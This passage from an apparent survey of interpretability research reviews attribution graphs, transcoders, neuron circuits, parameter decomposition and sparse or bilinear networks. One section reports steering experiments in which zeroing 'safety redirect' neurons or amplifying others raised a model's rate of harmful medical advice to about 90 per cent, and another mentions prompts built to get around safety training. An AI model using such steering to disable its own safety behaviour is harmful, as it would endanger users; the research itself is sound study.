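An error term has no incoming edges, so every trace that reaches one stops there. On some prompts this leaves almost nothing to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and odd capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like it. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

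Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but by default they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works if someone already has a suitable comparison in mind, so the method loses some of the advantage of not needing a hypothesis at the start.

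### Turning two steps into one

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent the model's computation even when its reconstruction is perfect. An early feature can write directly to later layers, so it can skip a step that the original model performs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph didn't show.

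Researchers have demonstrated the problem in a toy network with weights set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them:

e = max(0, a − b − 1)
f = max(0, b − a − 1)
g = max(0, c − d − 1)
h = max(0, d − c − 1)
i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. So i is 1 only when both pairs differ, and it depends only on the first layer's results.

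A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs to a two-layer network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final result directly, so the attribution graph would show a one-step calculation even though the network uses two steps. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps.

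The sparsity loss encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Joining four vectors of equal length makes a vector only twice as long as one of them, so the penalty for a feature that writes to four layers is at most twice the penalty for a feature that writes to one. The penalty for four separate features would be four times as large.

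The evidence from real language models is less clear. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. Early features taking over later steps could produce this pattern, but so could cross-layer features working as intended and replacing chains of repeated features with one early feature.

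Gemma 2 2B had memorised a common software licence and predicted "sell" at the end of a list of verbs in it. Per-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs, but the cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph suggested that the model was relying only on memorisation. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had therefore left out a mechanism that affected the model's output, although nobody knows the model's full calculation well enough to say which graph is more accurate overall.

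Possible remedies include penalising each decoder vector separately and limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write. An early test of separate penalties on Qwen 3 had little effect on how the active features were spread across layers. For now, researchers can build both kinds of graph and test any step that appears in only one of them.

### Replications by other groups

Other groups have rebuilt the method and found broadly similar results. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Several of the replications used an open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoders generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference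 wasn't large.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on small models. Its attribution graphs still hold attention fixed.

Training a transcoder to match the model's final output more closely doesn't necessarily improve the graphs built from it. In the joint review, this extra training on GPT-2 reduced the difference between the two models' predictions by about 40 per cent, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

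According to the review, transcoders can also break up the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but the graph for 57 + 39 doesn't directly explain how the model adds numbers in general. Researchers would need to combine the graphs for many prompts to explain that.

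Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that earlier researchers had traced through neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should predict a number above 11. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder matched the model's next token 59 per cent of the time, and its graph contained sensible features for larger numbers. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would raise the score for 62 even when the starting year was 1790. The neurons in the earlier study adjusted to the starting year. The difference may be partly because Goodfire chose its features from the graph for a single prompt, and some of them were useful only for starting years near 11.

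The same tools can work outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] and found that they matched or slightly beat sparse autoencoders in all six comparisons.

### Using connections to identify a feature's effect

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the text that activates it most and the tokens it directly promotes. Two features can look the same by both measures and still have different effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that were both active when a model was asked for the colour of grass and both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

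The features' connections explained the difference. The first fed features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second fed features for writing colours as the six-character hexadecimal codes that web pages use. Suppressing the second feature did change the answer when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green.

Ranking connections by virtual weight alone would bring in a lot of interference, so the researchers scaled each weight by how strongly the two features are active together:

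scaled weight = virtual weight × average(a_i a_j) / average(a_j)

Here a_i is the activation of the earlier feature and a_j is the activation of the later one, averaged over a large sample of text. This removes connections between features that never occur together. It also removes connections through which one feature keeps another inactive, because the two are rarely active at the same time.

To see whether the connections help in general, Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the position of the right feature from 0 for first place to 1 for last. A random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the text that activates each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than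 chance. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, and also adding its connections to later features improved it to 0.355.

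## Tracing through the network's own neurons and weights

The learned features in an attribution graph come from a second network, and a trace that reaches one of that network's error terms stops there. A graph of the model's own neurons has no error terms, because the model computes its output from those neurons. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons anyway, because they couldn't work out what many of them did.

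One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to things that seem unrelated. Early results for language models were worse. As Cammarata recounts, a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model scored neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year, which Cammarata started, used a language model to write explanations of neurons and found only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

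Superposition offered a reason for these failures, since features would have to share neurons in a network with more features than neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) mentions two other observations that discouraged researchers. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons.

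### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons because those comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, taken after the second matrix multiplication. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before that multiplication, which are the activations of the neurons themselves. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these activations and 4,096 outputs, one for each entry of the residual stream. Each neuron adds a whole vector to the stream, so information in one activation can be spread over thousands of outputs.

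The researchers tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should give "does" a higher probability than "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They ranked the units with integrated gradients, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their means.

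Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, but switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed that gap, even though the autoencoder circuits could include error terms, which should have helped them. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752 neurons at every token.

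Matched pairs of sentences are rare in ordinary text, so the researchers also ranked units without using the second sentence of each pair. MLP activations still needed considerably smaller circuits than the other units.

To find the connections between neurons, Arora and colleagues calculated how much of the output each connection accounts for:

flow from s to t = (contribution of s to t ÷ activation of t) × contribution of t to the output

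For example, suppose neuron t has an activation of 4, neuron s supplied 1 of that 4, and t contributes 2 to the gap between two logits. The flow from s to t is then ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The 1,000 highest-ranked neurons had up to 500,000 possible connections per example, and keeping about 100,000 of them gave a faithfulness above 80 per cent. A few hundred neurons can control this behaviour, but a list of the connections between them is still far too long to read.

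The researchers then repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had high scores. They picked out 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. Multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

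Finding the same two steps in a different model, using different units, makes it more likely that models compute the answer this way. The groups are less convincing, because they contain only 9 per cent of the high-scoring neurons and some labels fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The interventions are better evidence than the labels, although the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group.

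### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced this manual sorting with an automated pipeline. For each prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for every neuron. The first shows how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

The usual neuron labels, based on nearby text and the tokens a neuron directly promotes, can miss much of this. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained less and less of a neuron's activation after the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the prediction.

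To group neurons, ADAG measures the cosine similarity between their input lists and between their output lists, sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity ÷ (input similarity + output similarity)

Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore tend to end up in different groups. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with about 10 per cent for a standard clustering method. The groups still overlapped a lot, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and around 0 means overlapping ones.

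A language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's scores from each description. The pipeline keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.77 for the AI's descriptions of inputs and 0.78 for a human expert's. For descriptions of outputs, the AI averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison favours the AI because the pipeline used the same measure to pick the best of the AI's 20 attempts.

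On the Dallas question, the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Zeroing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Zeroing a "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Zeroing most of the other groups one at a time had little effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers had needed negative multiples of the learned features' activations to change the answer. Zeroing the capital-city group was enough here, which suggests that the neuron groups capture more of the mechanism, though the models are different.

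The researchers also studied a prompt in which the user complains about "ridiculous" advice and then asks about leftover pills. Without intervention, 28 per cent of the model's responses gave harmful medical advice. Zeroing 13 neurons that the pipeline had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 per cent, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5 to 21 per cent. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous" raised the share of harmful responses to 90 per cent. The researchers did not have to guess in advance that this word mattered. Across 150 rewordings of the prompt, the contributions of both groups of neurons correlated with how often the model gave harmful advice.

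### Does each neuron have one job?

A circuit of 200 neurons is much easier to understand if each neuron does one recognisable thing. A SwiGLU neuron can add its output vector to the stream or subtract it, depending on the sign of its activation, so it makes sense to count the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs.

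Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects as training continues. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

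Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They first ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass, which increased the model's loss (prediction error) by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later neurons used its output, and sorted the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare tornado mode.

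AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and described them. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test because random text is rarely related to what the neuron responds to, such as Colorado, so even a vague description would do well.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues had a model predict a neuron's activation at each token from its description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the predicted values reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a wrong description.

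### What neurons write to the stream

A neuron that responds to several things may still have a simple effect. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the token "John". It does this in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

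Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

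A neuron always writes along the same vector, so if that vector has one meaning, a researcher can describe the neuron's direct effect without knowing everything that activates it. But the Jacobian lens might miss a second concept, so the true figure could be higher than 1 per cent.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons were mostly better than keyword or similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better still. Adding neurons' output vectors to the stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

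### Weak activations and unusual text

Goodfire's results depend on ignoring weak activations, and Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job changes with the threshold. When weak activations are included, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and people connected to him, and the Titanic neuron responds to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Almost any two topics can seem related to someone looking for a link, so a fair test would need raters who don't know which answer the researchers expect.

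inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked how many neurons models need at each token. The study covered 23 open models and used the same limit as Tigges and colleagues, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
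| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

Goodfire's own figure also looks less impressive when all the active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the experts that the model selected for each token, but they left the shared expert, which processes every token, intact. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, it found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent.

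These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons. A few hundred neurons can be enough to choose between "is" and "are", but keeping the loss low takes more because it requires good predictions for every kind of text. Given these numbers, though, a complete explanation of a large model's output at even one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The researchers' choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers most need explanations that predict a model's behaviour in new situations. It suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around safety training. A neuron whose description is accurate on ordinary web text might behave differently on these.

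### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Neurons and learned features divide up a network's activations, while parameter decomposition divides up its weights. The goal is to write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input.

For example, the first layer of the small network computes a − b for p and 3b − a for q. We can split its weights into two pieces:

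- Piece 1 reads a − b, adds it to the sum for p and subtracts it from the sum for q.
- Piece 2 reads b and adds 2b to the sum for q.

Together, they give the original sums. Whether piece 2 is necessary depends on the input. With a = 2 and b = 1, removing it turns q off and changes the output from 2 to 5. With a = 4 and b = 1, q is already off because its sum is −1. Removing piece 2 lowers the sum to −3, so q stays off and the output doesn't change, even though b isn't zero.

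Each piece reads one direction and writes another, which makes it a matrix of rank one. In general, the decomposition of a weight matrix W is

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each v is the direction that a piece reads and each u is the direction it writes. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms even if they are in superposition.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, the first method of this kind to remove pieces as a test, and applied it to three toy models. The method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems but decomposed only slightly larger models. In April 2026, a third version, called VPD, decomposed a complete language model with four layers and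 67 million parameters (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026).

VPD trains a separate network to give each piece an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. If g is 0, multiplying the piece by any number from 0 to 1 should leave the model's output almost unchanged. If g is 1, the piece has to stay as it is. In between, the multiplier can be anything from g to 1. Training balances several goals:

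- The model's output probabilities should stay close to the original when the multipliers are random.
- They should also stay close when an optimiser picks the multipliers that do the most damage.
- The importances should be as low as possible.
- Each piece should be important on as few tokens as possible.
- The pieces should add up to the original weights.

The optimiser makes the test much stricter. If two pieces have equal and opposite effects on the output, removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the unimportant pieces at once might discard them. VPD has to keep both, because removing only one would change the output.

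### How well the pieces reproduce the model

VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 were important at an average token. Bushnaq and colleagues then measured how well the pieces predict text:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
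| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. Using only the important pieces therefore undoes most of what the model learned in training, even though the loss rises by less than 10 per cent. The 2.9 per cent rise in Goodfire's neuron experiment may also reflect a considerable loss of ability, although the conversion from loss to training completed would be different for a much larger model.

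The pieces also failed when the researchers ran the optimiser for more steps. The KL divergence between the original output and the new one, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack, but it is unclear how much it should withstand.

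VPD reproduced the MLP layers more accurately than transcoders trained in the usual way, for a given number of active units. Part of this advantage came from training VPD on the model's final output, which isn't usually done with transcoders. When the researchers trained both on the same objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better overall, but it still performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

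VPD also works on attention, which transcoders leave frozen. The pieces it finds in the attention weights often span several heads. In one case, a piece of the query matrix and a piece of the key matrix worked together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also built attribution graphs from the pieces and edited some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

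The post announcing VPD describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about, but the evidence so far comes from a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. A comment in the discussion *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* points out that the method would struggle to separate circuits used at every token. The training goals reward splitting a piece only if its parts matter on different inputs.

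### Is superposition the right explanation?

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, feature directions could be at right angles to each other without lining up with individual neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features, even if the network had fewer features than neurons.

Cammarata argues that researchers also misread some of the original evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. They assumed later neurons recombined these signals to recover the car feature. Cammarata now says no later neuron does this.

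Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. If a lack of space causes superposition, shrinking the network should have produced more mixing. This is good evidence about one image classifier, but it relies on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons were easy to interpret.

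Researchers at Anthropic still hold the opposite view of language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published two months before Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as polysemantic and treats superposition as the reason researchers need learned features.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. Even the total for attention and MLP layers together, 9,972, is below the model's 12,288 neurons. But the important pieces reproduce the model poorly,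 so VPD may have missed some mechanisms, especially rare ones.

If Linsefors is right, tracing one activation's effect would not be easy even if every neuron along the way had a single clear function, because the trace would still have to include interference in the residual stream.

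## Networks designed or trained to be easier to trace

The methods so far analyze a network that has already been trained. Researchers can also design or train a network so that signals have fewer routes to follow or the nonlinear steps are easier to calculate through. Each design below removes only one of the obstacles described earlier.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A connection with a weight of zero carries no interference. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

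Connecting each unit to fewer units in the next layer greatly reduces the number of routes a signal can take. A signal has 10³⁰ routes through ten layers if each unit feeds 1,000 units in the next layer, but only about a million if each unit feeds four.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a line. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did the task well with every unit outside it fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code about as well.

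One of these circuits decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
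3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
4. That number raises the logit for the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A person can trace the second neuron's activation to the output by hand, and reversing its sign should make the model output the other mark. But the circuit's neurons and attention channels also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections aren't used for this task. Some of the units also respond to other things in ordinary code.

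Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with no parts removed. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because it was a new claim about the whole model.

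### The price of sparsity, and a bridge to dense models

Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its circuits and its predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else.

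Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still call this a challenge in their November 2026 review. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes sparse models with about 416 million parameters, trained on steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest has roughly 42 million nonzero weights, a tenth of the total.

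To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP step. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers.

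### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits too, but these did not always match what the models did.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule the model had no reason to have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". A search that removes thousands of units has many chances to find a combination that happens to produce the desired output.

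Other circuits did a real task in the wrong way. The model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence, and Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero. They had apparently learned to choose the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender.

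Normalisation made the problem worse because the smaller divisor enlarged the circuit's contribution, as it does in self-repair. When Drori kept the divisor at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger.

These results concern the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori also set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. A commenter on Drori's post suggested instead removing sets of units chosen at random or chosen to cause damage, as VPD does when it splits up weights. The quotation-mark circuit has better support because Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of its nodes by patching activations.

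Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost accuracy on new text this way and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight everywhere else instead could recover at most 25 per cent.

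In a sparse model trained on stories, 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15 per cent did. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a short, reliable explanation.

### Sparse activations and sparse attention

A model can also have fewer routes if it keeps all its weights but uses only a few neurons at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, at most eight of which can be active at any token. At each token, there are then at most 8⁵, or 32,768, routes through one active neuron in each layer, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁹ if every neuron were active.

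The neurons were also easier to describe. Using only a written description, a language model could tell whether a neuron was active with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction error and 50 per cent for guessing. For 15 prompts, the researchers searched for circuits that kept at least 95 per cent of the probability of the model's answer. They found circuits for 14 of the prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. Drori's criticism may apply here too, since they zeroed all the other neurons and chose each circuit for a single prompt.

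*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes making attention sparse in existing models by training them further with a penalty on links between tokens. The resulting circuits used up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. This method takes much less compute than training a sparse model from the start, but it doesn't simplify the MLP layers.

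### Bilinear layers: products without gates

A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two signals, n = swish(g) × u. A bilinear neuron leaves out the swish, so n = g × u. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed that researchers can then analyse the layer from its weights, without running any inputs. The layer computes

output = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

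where x is the input vector, W and V hold the two sets of input weights, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and P holds the output weights.

For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, with g = a + 2b and u = 3a − b. Multiplying these out gives

n = 3a² + 5ab − 2b²

The coefficients 3, 5 and −2 are the same for every input, because no gate opens or closes. With a = 2 and b = 1, n is 20. Replacing a with 0 changes n to −2, so the removal effect of a is 22. The effect of a still depends on b, but one short formula covers every input.

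A layer that reads a stream of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million of these coefficients for each output direction. To simplify them, Pearce and colleagues put the coefficients for one output direction into a symmetric matrix and calculate its eigenvectors v and eigenvalues λ. The output in that direction is then

λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few terms are enough.

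Take a feature that should be active only when a sentence contains both a negation (m = 1) and a negative idea (s = 1). The product ms does this. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which give

ms = ¼(m + s)² − ¼(m − s)²

If only one of the two is present, the terms are ¼ and −¼, so they cancel. If both are present, the terms are 1 and 0, and the feature is active.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One feature promoted positive words when the current token was a negation such as "not" and other features were promoting negative words. It had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), and the two corresponding terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but two terms also approximated most features well when those features were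 active, including in models with 162 million and 335 million parameters.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, many of the main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. Others responded to stray pixels near the edge of the image, which showed that the classifier had overfitted. Without running any images through the classifier, the researchers used these eigenvectors to design masks that made it misread digits.

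The change raises the loss only slightly. When trained on the same amount of data, a bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and a SwiGLU model 1.321. When trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost disappeared. Pearce and colleagues also gradually removed the swish from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than after ordinary further training.

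The simple formula covers only one layer, however. A second bilinear layer multiplies the first one's products together, giving products of up to four inputs, and six layers give products of up to 64. Attention and normalisation add further nonlinear steps. In deep models, the analysis also needs meaningful output directions as a starting point. Pearce and colleagues took these from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis again depends on a second, separately trained network.

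### Removing the shared divisor

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced each normalisation divisor in GPT-2 with a constant, its average value, so that activations could no longer affect each other through it. Replacing all the divisors at once ruins the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement.

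The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. This table shows the loss on varied text, after removing passages with tokens that did not occur in the training data:

| Model | Original | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

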